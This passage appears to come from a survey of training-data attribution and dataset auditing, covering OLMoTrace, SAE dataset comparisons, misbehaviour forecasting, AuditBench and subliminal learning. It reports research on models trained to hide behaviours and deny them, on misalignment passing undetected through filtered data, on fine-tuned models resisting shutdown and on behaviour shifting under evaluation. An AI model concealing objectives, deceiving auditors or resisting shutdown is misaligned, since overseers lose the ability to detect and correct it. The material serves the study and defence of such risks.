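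Their first experiment used the same three-million-parameter design. They measured how strongly each training token belonged to the induction pattern, then multiplied the loss on the strongest tokens by a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models at each weight. With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With 2 or 4, they formed earlier and became stronger. Normal training usually produced one induction head and sometimes two, while a weight of 4 often produced three.

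Unsurprisingly, a network that isn't trained to predict repeated sequences doesn't learn to copy them, and a simple search for repeated word pairs might have picked out many of the same tokens. The method's contribution is that it found them by measuring the network. The intervention was not perfectly targeted, since the heads' responses to numbers, opening brackets and parts of words also changed in the models trained with a weight of 0.

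These results contrast with those of the Pythia experiments. Cancelling 95% of the samples at random left plenty of repeated sequences in the rest, and induction heads still developed. Removing the incentive to predict repeated sequences wherever they occurred nearly prevented them from forming. Induction heads seem to depend on a pattern spread across the whole corpus, which a ranked list of examples describes poorly.

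The second experiment used the bracket task, in which Nested and Equal-Count both fit the training data perfectly. Wang and Murfet measured how each training string affects each solution's complexity, given by the local learning coefficient. In theory, adding strings that make one solution more complex should favour the other. Two kinds of string stood out:

- "Almost nested" strings are properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, such as `((()))))`. They had the larger effect on Nested.
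- "Almost equal" strings have two brackets too many of one kind and mostly stay in a state where more brackets have closed than opened, such as `)))()()(`. They had the larger effect on Equal-Count.

Both rules reject all of these strings, so no added example shows which rule is right. Wang and Murfet made two modified datasets, each with extra strings of one kind, and trained 100 networks on each version of the data. They measured accuracy on the excluded strings, where a network that follows Nested scores near 1 and one that follows Equal-Count scores near 0.

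| Training data | Mean accuracy on excluded strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

When the training data contained more "almost nested" strings, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. Consistent with the theory, measured complexity had risen for Nested solutions and hardly changed for Equal-Count solutions.

The other result is harder to interpret, because the method chose useful data but was wrong about why it worked. More networks learned Nested, as intended, but the "almost equal" strings were supposed to achieve this by making Equal-Count more complex. Instead, both solutions became less complex, and Nested's complexity fell further. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a method based on infinitesimal changes, the same weakness that gave 1.41 for the line.

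All of this work used tiny models. Estimating susceptibilities takes a lot of compute, and Wang and Murfet had estimates for only about 4,000 steps' worth of training data in the induction experiment, so they repeated that data for up to about 20,000 steps.

### Which examples mattered, and what they taught

We could learn only a limited amount from even a perfect attribution method. For the line, we learn that (3, 6) raised w, and there is nothing more to explain because w is the only weight. With millions of weights, we can know that an example mattered without knowing which of its many properties the network picked up.

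The kind of credit one wants to assign also matters. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?*, divide a decision among the training cases without asking what would happen if any were missing. They fit a linear model to the network's representation and write its output as a weighted sum of the training cases' outcomes. For the line, the prediction at x = 4 is 6.57, to which the three points contribute 0.29, 1.14 and 5.14. Removing the third point lowers the prediction by only 2.57, because the other two then count for more. The 5.14 is the third point's share of the fitted model's answer, while the 2.57 is how much training without that point would have changed the answer.

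*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) notes that when developers use attribution to choose data, the examples that most influenced a model in the past are not necessarily the best ones to show it next. It argues that attribution's contribution is to explain why some data work better. A ranking explains this only if someone can work out what the top examples have in common. The string of repeated "Aczg" was easy to interpret because researchers already knew that induction heads copy repeated sequences. Without that knowledge, they could reasonably have concluded that the head was for recognising encoded data.

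One way to test such an interpretation is to make new examples that have the supposed property and little else. Chen, Luo and Pan had a language model describe the patterns in the 2,000 most influential samples for the smallest Pythia model and write programs to generate text with the same patterns. Adding this text to the training data raised the induction score by 10–16% in all four model sizes, which is good evidence that the repetitive structure itself was responsible. The artificial text worked better than the real samples when up to 50,000 examples were added, but worse at 100,000. Chen, Luo and Pan suspect that the programs had too few patterns to keep the text varied at that scale.

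## What an audit of the dataset can reveal about behaviour

In a dataset audit, someone examines training data to document their content or to predict what a model trained on them will do, whereas attribution starts from a trained network and works back to its data. An audit can happen before training, when removing a bad example takes almost no effort, and the simplest kinds don't involve a model.

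### Documentation

In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, in which its makers record why they made it, what it contains, how they collected it and what it is suitable for. Datasheets are voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act requires companies that release general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the official template, a six-page form in three sections. The company identifies itself, the model and the broad types of data, then lists its sources (public and private datasets, scraped websites, user data, synthetic data), and finally explains how it handled copyright restrictions and illegal content.

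The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and enforcement is due to start a year later. Companies have until August 2027 to document older models. Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries in January 2026 and found five, none from a major provider.

The law is meant to help people enforce their rights, including copyright, so the summary has to be comprehensive rather than technically detailed. A newspaper could learn from it that a company had scraped news sites, but the summary would be little help in predicting a model's behaviour. For the bracket networks, a summary like this would record the number and length of the strings, which would not be enough to work out even which rules fit the data.

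### Counting and searching

Anyone with access to a corpus can check what is in it. In *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues used counting and searching to run sixteen analyses on more than 35 terabytes of text. They found that about half of the documents in two widely used collections, RedPajama and LAION-2B-en, were duplicates. They also found personal information, toxic language and questions from benchmarks used to test models.

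Benchmark questions in the training data can make a model look more capable than it is. To measure this contamination, *Infini-gram mini* (2025) cuts each question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters, starting a new piece at every word, and computes

η = (pieces that occur in the corpus) / (all pieces).

A question counts as clean if η, the share of its pieces that occur in the corpus, is below 20%, and dirty if η is at least 80%. If 34 of a question's 40 pieces occur in the corpus, η is 85%, so the question is dirty and the model had a chance to memorise it. Finding out whether it did would require comparing the model's accuracy on dirty questions with its accuracy on clean questions of similar difficulty.

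Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace* to find stretches of a model's answer that occur word for word in its training data and are not part of a longer match. It works with the OLMo models, whose developers publish all of their training data. For the largest model, that is 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens. Scanning the whole corpus for every answer would take far too long, so OLMoTrace uses a list of every position in the corpus, sorted in advance alphabetically by the text that follows each one. The sorting puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, and a search that halves the list at every step can find them in about 42 steps.

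Most matches are uninformative because common phrases occur everywhere. To filter them, OLMoTrace multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest product, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. A match of three tokens that each make up 0.001% of the corpus has a product of 10⁻¹⁵, so it ranks ahead of a match of six tokens at 1% each, which has a product of 10⁻¹². The whole search takes about four and a half seconds.

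When OLMo solved a competition problem in combinatorics, OLMoTrace found one line of the model's working, 10!/(4!(10 − 4)!) = 210, in the fine-tuning data. The model may have copied this line or worked it out from many similar ones. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the answer, or as evidence that it is true. Exact search also misses sources that differ slightly in wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did much worse than another method on code passages of more than 15 tokens with renamed variables, since every new name interrupts the match.

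### Turning documents into lists of concepts

A search engine can only find what someone thinks of searching for. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use SAEs to find properties of a dataset that nobody has named in advance. To compare two datasets, they:

1. run every document through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and record its activation at each token in one of the later layers;
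2. use an SAE with 65,536 features to rewrite each activation as a short list of active features;
3. keep each feature's highest value anywhere in the document, which gives one long list of numbers per document, the SAE embedding;
4. treat a feature as present in the document if it was active at all;
5. work out the share of documents in each dataset that contain each feature, and subtract one share from the other.

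If a feature for clarifying questions appears in 300 of 1,000 documents in one dataset and 100 of 1,000 in the other, the difference is 20 percentage points. A language model then writes new labels for the 200 features with the largest differences and condenses the labels into at most ten hypotheses. Another language model checks each hypothesis against every document.

The model that reads the documents doesn't have to be the one that wrote them or the one that will learn from them. Chughtai and colleagues' objection to SAEs also matters less here, because the aim is to describe the text, not the network's computation.

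Jiang and colleagues tested the SAE method on known differences between datasets, such as the genre of a film or the tone of an answer. They scored each of the top five features 1 if it matched the true difference and 0.5 if it described a related property. The average was 0.75 for films and 0.80 for tone. GPT-5 scored 0.90 and 0.78 by reading both datasets and describing the main difference, so the SAE had no clear advantage on easy comparisons.

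It did better when they compared the answers of several models to the same 1,000 prompts. Grok-4 asked users for more details 46 points more often than any of the nine other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro began with an eager phrase such as "Of course!" 51 points more often. In another comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash laid out its reasoning in a structured way 19 points more often on programming problems when its instructions stated that someone was evaluating it. On average, the SAE's hypotheses described bigger differences than those from two methods that used only language models, and the SAE needed fewer tokens:

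| Comparison | SAE | Language model, summarising | Language model, clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, each against nine others | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
| LLaVA-NeXT against Vicuna 7B | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without extra instructions | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

The SAE saves the most tokens in the first row because it processes each answer once and can reuse the embedding, whereas a language model has to process the answers again for every comparison. Token counts are only a rough guide to price, though, because many of the SAE's tokens went through a 70-billion-parameter model and the figures leave out the cost of training the SAE.

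The method can only find differences for which the SAE has a feature. This SAE was trained on conversations with chatbots, and when Jiang and colleagues used its features to search for documents with a given property, the search worked best on text written by models.

### From present to learned

The same embeddings can reveal properties that tend to occur together. Jiang and colleagues use a normalised version of PMI,

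log(P_ij / (P_i P_j)) / (−log P_ij),

where P_i is now the share of documents that contain feature i, and P_ij the share that contain both i and j. The result is 1 if the two features always occur together and 0 if they co-occur as often as chance would predict. Two features that are each in 2% of documents, and both in 1.5%, score 0.86. Most high scores are obvious, such as "dog" with "pet", so the researchers keep only pairs whose labels have little in common.

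Jiang and colleagues looked for correlated features in 10,000 of the examples that the Allen Institute for AI used to fine-tune Tulu 3 from Llama 3.1 8B. Features for mathematics, lists and LaTeX in the prompts correlated with a feature for hope in the answers. The correlation came from maths problems whose answers contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". Tulu's developers had used a language model to write these answers, and the format they asked it to follow included the phrase. Jiang and colleagues also asked a language model to look for correlations in the same data, but it did not find this one.

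The audit had shown that the phrase was in the data and accompanied certain kinds of prompt, so a model could have learned to associate them. It had not shown whether Tulu 3 had done so, or which property of the prompts it had associated with the phrase. To find out, Jiang and colleagues wrote new prompts in which they varied five properties separately. Tulu 3 did produce the phrase, mainly for problems with several parts and a character in the story. Some programming questions with those two properties also triggered it, although the pattern had come from maths. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, another model fine-tuned from the same base, never used the phrase, so the base model is an unlikely source.

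Retraining on different data would provide even stronger evidence. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) uses this method to study models that contradict the user. It varied the number of training examples in which a model rejects false statements or accepts true ones, and compared training mixes with and without a dataset called CoCoNot. Leaving out CoCoNot lowered the background rate of rebuttals. The paper argues that many strange behaviours, including these rebuttals, come from accidental correlations that arise when developers combine datasets built for different purposes.

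Preference data, in which each prompt has a preferred and a rejected answer, give an auditor a better idea of what training will reward. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use statistical tests to find the SAE features that differ most between the two kinds of answer. Their reasoning starts from the ideal result of this kind of training, in which the probability of an answer y to a prompt x is

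π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

Here π₀ is the model before training, r is the reward and β controls how strongly training penalises departures from π₀. If the reward is a sum of contributions from separate concepts, each concept multiplies the probability by its own factor. With β = 0.25, a concept that adds 0.5 to the reward makes an answer about seven times (e²) as likely, relative to an otherwise similar answer without it. This happens whether or not the developers meant to reward that concept.

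The formula also shows why the data alone are not enough to predict a model's behaviour. An answer that π₀ almost never gives will remain rare after multiplication by seven, so the same preferences can have different effects on different models. Bhalla and colleagues confirmed one of their concerns by training a model on Dolci, a widely used preference dataset. The model became easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers.

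### Forecasting a trait before training

Researchers can also try to predict a dataset's effect from the direction it pushes a model's activations. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions in activation space for character traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. Researchers commonly find such a direction by subtracting one average activation from another, as with the refusal direction. To screen a dataset, they run its examples through the model before fine-tuning and measure how far the activations extend along the direction, which is called the projection. If the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the average activation is (2, 1), the projection is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. An ordinary dataset with an average of (1, 1) has a projection of 1.4, so the first dataset leans towards the trait.

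*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used eight directions to compare two styles of training text, instructed and immersive, that teach a model a false fact. The directions scored perfectly at recognising the traits in held-out examples, but their readings of the training text were much less clear. Across seven facts, the instructed text consistently projected further towards sycophancy than the immersive text, by 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations. It also projected further towards dishonesty and manipulativeness, though less reliably, and slightly less far towards "evil". The paper warns that text written in another style might not give the same signal. A comparison of two kinds of text also can't provide a false-alarm rate.

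Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, made forecasts that they could check. They averaged the activations of the training examples to get a list h, then added a multiple of it to the model's activations while the model answered test questions:

a′ = a + αh.

The model's weights stay the same, and its answers serve as the forecast. Their datasets looked harmless and did not mention the preference they were meant to instil. For Qwen3-14B, the percentages of answers that named each target as a favourite were:

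| Target | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

Two forecasts were close, the one for Reagan was far too low, and the one for New York was a false alarm, since the preference almost disappeared. Even these figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Wang, Xu and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. Someone who didn't know the outcome couldn't choose α this way, and the choice matters a lot. With four training examples about Reagan, the forecast was 17.6% at α = 2 and zero at α = 3, where the model tends to produce nonsense. The method is faster than fine-tuning, though, taking about 450 seconds for pandas compared with 2,500.

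### How accurate are the forecasts?

The largest test so far is by Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets, measured 16 kinds of misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions, and asked forecasters which kinds would increase. Leading language models that read samples of the data did poorly, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65. The AUROC is the probability that a forecaster gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case in which the misbehaviour increased than to a randomly chosen case in which it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

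Chen, Lee and colleagues improved the forecasts by splitting up the task. An AI agent searches the whole dataset for signs of corruption, and a language model rates how coherently those signs push towards each kind of misbehaviour. A simple statistical model combines that rating with the highest rating for any misbehaviour, how often the misbehaviour emerged in other training runs, and how often the target model already shows it. This raised the AUROC to 0.80 on models and datasets that were not used to fit the forecaster. The forecast relied almost entirely on the highest rating for any misbehaviour, so the method may be better at recognising a generally harmful dataset than at predicting what the harm will be.

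False alarms are still a problem. The forecaster was right 69.7% of the time on a test set in which misbehaviour increased in half the cases. In the original test set, it increased in only about 22%. If the forecaster is equally accurate on increases and non-increases, then out of 1,000 cases with the original mix it would catch about 153 of the 220 increases and raise 236 false alarms, so about three in five alarms would be false. A developer could accept this if an alarm only led to a closer look, but not if it meant throwing the dataset away.

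Chen, Lee and colleagues also used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. Models trained on the remaining examples usually did better on the multiple-choice questions. In open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1, the only model tested this way, the improvement was within the margin of error.

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, compared reading with experiment as ways to predict the side effects of fine-tuning. For each of 24 traits, they fine-tuned three models on 50 demonstrations of that trait and measured how all the other traits changed. When Claude Opus 5.5 predicted these changes from descriptions of the traits and the experiment, its predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.35 with the results. Instructing a model to show the trait, without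 any training, gave a correlation of 0.58. The best predictor, at 0.71, was how the other two models changed when fine-tuned on the same trait.

Some of the side effects would be hard to guess from the examples. For example, training for cooperation made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. The side effects also depended on the training method. For the same target traits, the effects of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning had a correlation of only 0.42, so an auditor has to know both what the data contain and how a developer will use them.

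People find this kind of forecast difficult too. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, gave 21 machine-learning researchers small datasets that looked ordinary but changed a model's behaviour in some unrelated way. The researchers chose from eight possible behaviours and were right 63% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because most datasets caused several of the eight. A version of GPT-5.6 was right 86% of the time, partly because when it missed the behaviour a dataset was meant to cause, it usually answered that the model would resist being shut down, which was true of 67% of the datasets. It named the intended behaviour 57% of the time, compared with 21% for the researchers and 12.5% for guessing. These datasets came from a search for surprising effects, so the figures are probably too pessimistic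 for ordinary data.

### Auditing the model instead

An auditor can also examine the trained model instead of predicting its behaviour from the data. In 2025 Anthropic ran an auditing game in which teams with different kinds of access to a model tried to discover an objective its trainers had hidden in it. Comparing auditing methods requires more than one model, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56, all made from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or opposing AI regulation.

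To instil each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained all the models not to admit to the behaviour. The auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model, used one additional tool at a time and ended with ten guesses. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

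| Auditor's tools | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes many openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes many first lines for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus pushing activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes used a tool too little, could not tell useful evidence from noise, or did not turn good evidence into the right guess.

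The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of audits of models trained on documents, but much less often when the models were trained on conversations. Models trained on descriptions of their own behaviour were more likely to disclose it.

The auditor had no tool that gave it access to the training data, so these rates do not show how much the data would have helped. It would probably have helped a great deal here, since the training documents describe the behaviour outright. Sheshadri and colleagues have released the data along with the models, so other researchers can run the same audits with and without the data.

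## What an audit of the dataset can miss

Even an auditor who reads all the training data can fail to predict how fine-tuning will change a model. Sometimes the examples never mention the new behaviour. In other cases their content is plain, but they affect the model's behaviour far beyond their subject.

### A preference hidden in numbers

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers often filter those outputs first to remove anything unwanted. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, showed that a trait can get through the filter. Their main experiment, which *Nature* published in April 2026, had five steps:

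1. Give a model a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's messages) telling it to love owls. This is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers such as 285, 574, 384.
3. Throw away every answer that contains anything except numbers in a strict format.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining answers, without the system prompt. This is the student.
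5. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

*LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (Nature Asia, 2026) reports that students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. Students of a teacher with no favourite did so 12% of the time, so training on numbers was not enough by itself to produce the higher rate. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect with cats and Qwen2.5 7B. The original model chose cats in 3.1% of answers, a student of an ordinary teacher in 2.9%, and a student of a teacher that favoured cats in 91.1%.

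Misalignment, a more worrying trait, passed from teacher to student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues used a misaligned teacher to write step-by-step solutions to maths problems, and kept only solutions that were correct and looked harmless. The student trained on these solutions became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. Misalignment also passed through number sequences, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

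To check whether the filters had missed something, Cloud and colleagues asked language models to classify the data, showed models examples in a prompt to see whether they picked up the trait, and read many examples themselves. None of these checks reliably revealed the trait. Wang, Xu and colleagues had a similar result with the four datasets from their forecasts. A keyword search and GPT-4o's judgement of the text both predicted zero bias for all four, including the Reagan dataset, which had the largest effect.

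Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano gave the preference to students based on GPT-4.1 nano but not to students based on Qwen2.5. This is the best evidence that the signal is not ordinary meaning, because if the numbers had contained a general hint about owls, a different capable model should have learned from it too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same saved weights.

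### Why the starting weights matter

A short calculation explains most of this. Let θ₀ be the starting weights that teacher and student share, and suppose that training moved the teacher to θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is small. Let J be the derivative of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, for the inputs in the distillation data. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student minimises half the squared difference, its first step is

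η JᵀJΔ,

where η is the step size. The inner product of this step with Δ is

η ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²,

which cannot be negative because it is a squared length. The student therefore moves partly in the direction in which the teacher moved, unless Δ has no effect on these outputs, in which case it does not move at all. The argument never mentions what the outputs are about. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind, and Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, derives the student's first step in this form.

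Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, which both start at zero. Its number output is a, and its score for owls is a + b. Training the teacher to like owls raises both weights by 0.1, so its owl score rises to 0.2 and its number output to 0.1. A student with the same starting weights learns only from the teacher's number output. It raises a to 0.1 and leaves b at zero, so its owl score rises to 0.1, half of the teacher's. In a different network whose owl score is b − a, matching the same number output would lower the score to −0.1. In a real network, the way outputs depend on weights changes with the starting point, so matching the teacher's numbers doesn't reliably raise the owl score of a student that started elsewhere.

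Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a digit classifier, which is small enough to test the explanation directly. The network has ten outputs for the digits and a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits in the usual way, and nobody trains its extra outputs. The student then learns to match only the extra outputs, on images of random noise. It never sees a handwritten digit, a label or one of the teacher's digit scores. Li, Ying and colleagues measured how well such students classify real digits:

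| Student | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.2% |
| Different starting weights | 9.5% |
| No training | 8.4% |
| Same start, training only the layers that all outputs share | 73.1% |
| Same start, training only the layer for the extra outputs | 8.4% |

Guessing would give about 10%. As the calculation suggests, the student learns through the shared layers, because only there can matching the extra outputs affect its digit outputs. Noise images worked better than real digits. Li, Ying and colleagues think this is because noise exercises the network more broadly. They found the same pattern in Qwen, where random-number prompts led to 90.8% cat answers, gibberish to 63.1% and medical questions to 34.3%. So an auditor can't assume that meaningless data are safer.

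The calculation covers one small step and does not give the size of the effect. In digit classifiers, Madl used the cosine between the student's first step and Δ to predict the size, and its rank correlation with actual transfer was about 0.95. But this test requires the teacher's weights, which someone with only the data doesn't have, and Madl found it unreliable for language models.

The calculation also does not directly cover the owl experiment, because a system prompt does not change any weights, so Δ is zero for that teacher. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) helps to connect the two. It reports that a prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like adding one fixed vector to the model's activations, which a change in weights could also do. Fine-tuning gave the student a similar vector. When the researchers removed the vector from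 the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the trait passed to the student.

This also helps explain why some traits do not transfer. Adding the vector for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs to Qwen's activations never made it name the animal, and students did not acquire those preferences either. A model's vectors were also poor at helping it predict another model's numbers. OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting number sequences that Qwen had written.

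Shared starting weights are not always necessary, however. Madl trained students on a teacher's predictions with one target word left out of the loss. The students' probability for that word still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its starting value, and the rise did not depend on shared starting weights. A language model's output layer uses similar weights for some groups of tokens, so raising the probability of other tokens in the missing word's group can raise that word's probability too.

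### How easily does it happen?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile. Most experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes each weight matrix W₀ and trains a small addition to it,

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where B and A are thin matrices, r is the rank of their product and α sets its scale. Nief and colleagues found that traits transferred best at intermediate ranks and not at all when they trained all the weights. The system prompt mattered too. One student that learned from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in only 13% when it had none.

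A July 2026 reply, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, disputes the claim about rank. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate (the setting for the size of each training step) for every rank. With a learning rate tuned separately for each rank and more data, traits transferred at every rank. They also transferred when all the weights were trained, with up to a million examples. Training twice on 25,800 different examples worked better than training 40 times on 10,000.

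So "artifact" is too strong a word, but the finding about system prompts still matters for testing, because a test with the wrong prompt can miss a trait that users will later encounter. Sampling answers can also miss a trait early in training. In one run, the probability of "cat" rose steadily for about a thousand steps while the model still almost never answered "cat".

### Weak signals that add up

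The teacher in the owl experiment writes new data. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, started instead with existing preference data. They chose subsets that changed a model's behaviour in a particular way, although no single example seemed related to the change. Some models acquired a favourite animal or a different persona. Others answered in a language that did not occur in the subset.

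Their explanation treats a language model as a table of log-probabilities. They suppose that, for a system prompt s, a user's prompt p and a response r,

log Pr(r | s, p) ≈ ⟨φ(s), ψ(p, r)⟩,

where φ(s) is a vector for the system prompt, ψ(p, r) is a vector for the example, and the brackets mean their inner product. Vectors with about 10,000 coordinates capture much of the real table. In this picture, a behaviour is a direction, much like the trait directions that auditors use for forecasts. An example about tax law or cookery usually has some small positive or negative component along the direction for "loves owls", and fine-tuning responds to the sum.

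Suppose each of 10,000 examples pushes a model by 0.01 towards owls, and by 1 forwards or backwards at random along an unrelated direction. The pushes towards owls add up to 100. The random pushes mostly cancel, leaving a total of about √10,000, which is also 100. In a sample of 100 examples, the totals would be 1 towards owls and about 10 along the unrelated direction. The random pushes in a small sample would therefore obscure the push towards owls, even if an auditor could measure each push exactly.

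These effects also appear in students with other architectures. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used a small OLMo model to choose data associated with sycophancy or misalignment, then trained that model and four unrelated ones on it. All five showed more of the intended trait than when trained on a random subset.

The shared-start calculation can't explain this, because unrelated models have no common Δ. The log-linear account instead needs the assumption that different models have roughly the same vectors ψ for prompts and responses, which Shetty, Syla and Li (2026) state in notes for a lecture on the paper. They note that the structure behind these vectors emerges only during training, so the models presumably acquire similar vectors by learning from similar text.

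Shetty, one of the paper's authors, and the two note-takers apply the same account to ordinary subliminal learning. That can't be quite right if the vectors are equally universal for all text, because number sequences would then transfer the owl preference from GPT-4.1 nano to Qwen, and they don't. The vectors may be more universal for ordinary sentences than for lists of random numbers. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* also reports transfer between model families with open-ended prompts, but says the method isn't strictly subliminal because associations with the target remain in the text.

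### Plain content with broad effects

In a study published in *Nature* in January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security holes. The models then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. In the control experiments, summarised in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), secure code did not produce the effect, nor did insecure code presented as educational.

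An auditor with some knowledge of programming would notice the security holes, but would find it hard to predict that training on this code will affect the model's advice about everyday life. The educational control makes this prediction harder, because it suggests that the same kind of code can have a different effect depending on why the user seems to want it. Shetty, Syla and Li suggest that the fine-tuning moved the model in a generally malicious direction. A model changed in that way would be likely to produce the training examples, but so would a model with a narrower change that affected only code, and an auditor can't tell from the examples which change will occur.

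A dataset can weaken a model's safety training without containing anything objectionable, so it is risky to treat insecure code as a simple marker of danger. Wang, Xu and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 40.8% of their attack-style test prompts before fine-tuning. The rate rose to 45.4% after training on insecure code, 47.9% after training on secure code, and 44.9% after training on ordinary instructions with no safety content. The test measured resistance to attacks, not the spontaneous hostility that Betley and colleagues saw, so the results don't contradict theirs.

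Models can also combine hints from many documents. Suppose one document puts an unnamed city 340 kilometres from London, another puts it 880 kilometres from Berlin, and a third puts it 1,050 kilometres from Madrid. Together they identify the city as Paris, though none of them names it. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned models on five tasks in which the examples implied a fact without stating it. The models could state the fact and use it in new tasks without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4 did this better than GPT-3.5.

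In some cases, fine-tuning taught a model a fact that a model with the same examples in its prompt could not infer. Asking a language model what a batch of documents implies is therefore an unreliable way to check what fine-tuning will teach. Deleting every sentence that states a fact is also not enough to keep a model from learning it. Similarly, the months' representations still formed a circle after Karkada and colleagues removed the months' direct co-occurrences.

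The missing hint may even be in another dataset. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies models that use facts from earlier training data to make inferences about later examples. Someone who audits only the later data won't see those facts. Unlike the owl preference, such an inference doesn't require a teacher with the same starting weights. A person with all the documents could make it too, although it would be hard to find the few relevant ones among millions.

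### Using the model to read the data

Some of these signals become readable when an auditor can consult the model. Hu and colleagues begin with a proof about data from a teacher with a system prompt s\*. Let p(y | x, s) be the original model's probability for answer y to question x under system prompt s. If one keeps the weights fixed and looks for the prompt that best predicts the data, the expected loss is

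constant + KL(p(· | x, s\*) ‖ p(· | x, s)),

averaged over the questions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is zero only if the two are identical. The teacher's own prompt therefore gives the lowest possible loss, and under mild conditions no other prompt matches it.

The right prompt's advantage in predicting the data can be too small to notice in one example. Suppose a model writes an even digit 60% of the time when prompted about owls and 50% of the time otherwise. The average loss per digit is 0.673 with the right prompt and 0.693 without it. That difference of 0.02 is negligible for one digit, but over 10,000 digits it adds up to about 200, which makes the data about e²⁰⁰ times as likely under the right prompt. The auditor needs the model to measure this, because the 60% depends on how that model responds to the word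 "owls".

The proof doesn't provide a way to find the prompt among all possible texts. Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, first uses gradients to tune a list of artificial token vectors in place of the system prompt. It then has the model repeat its system prompt in words, and builds the answer one sentence at a time, keeping the versions that best predict the data. On number sequences from Qwen, SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. GPT-5.4-mini, which was given examples and feedback on the scores of the prompts it proposed, never did.

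SALVE also identified the animal and could recover the teacher's prompt from data that hardly changed the preferences of Llama students trained in the usual way. The preference emerged when Hu and colleagues either added 16 meaningless tokens to the students' system prompt during training and testing, or trained only the table that turns tokens into vectors. So whether a student acquired the trait that SALVE found in the data depended on how the researchers trained the student.

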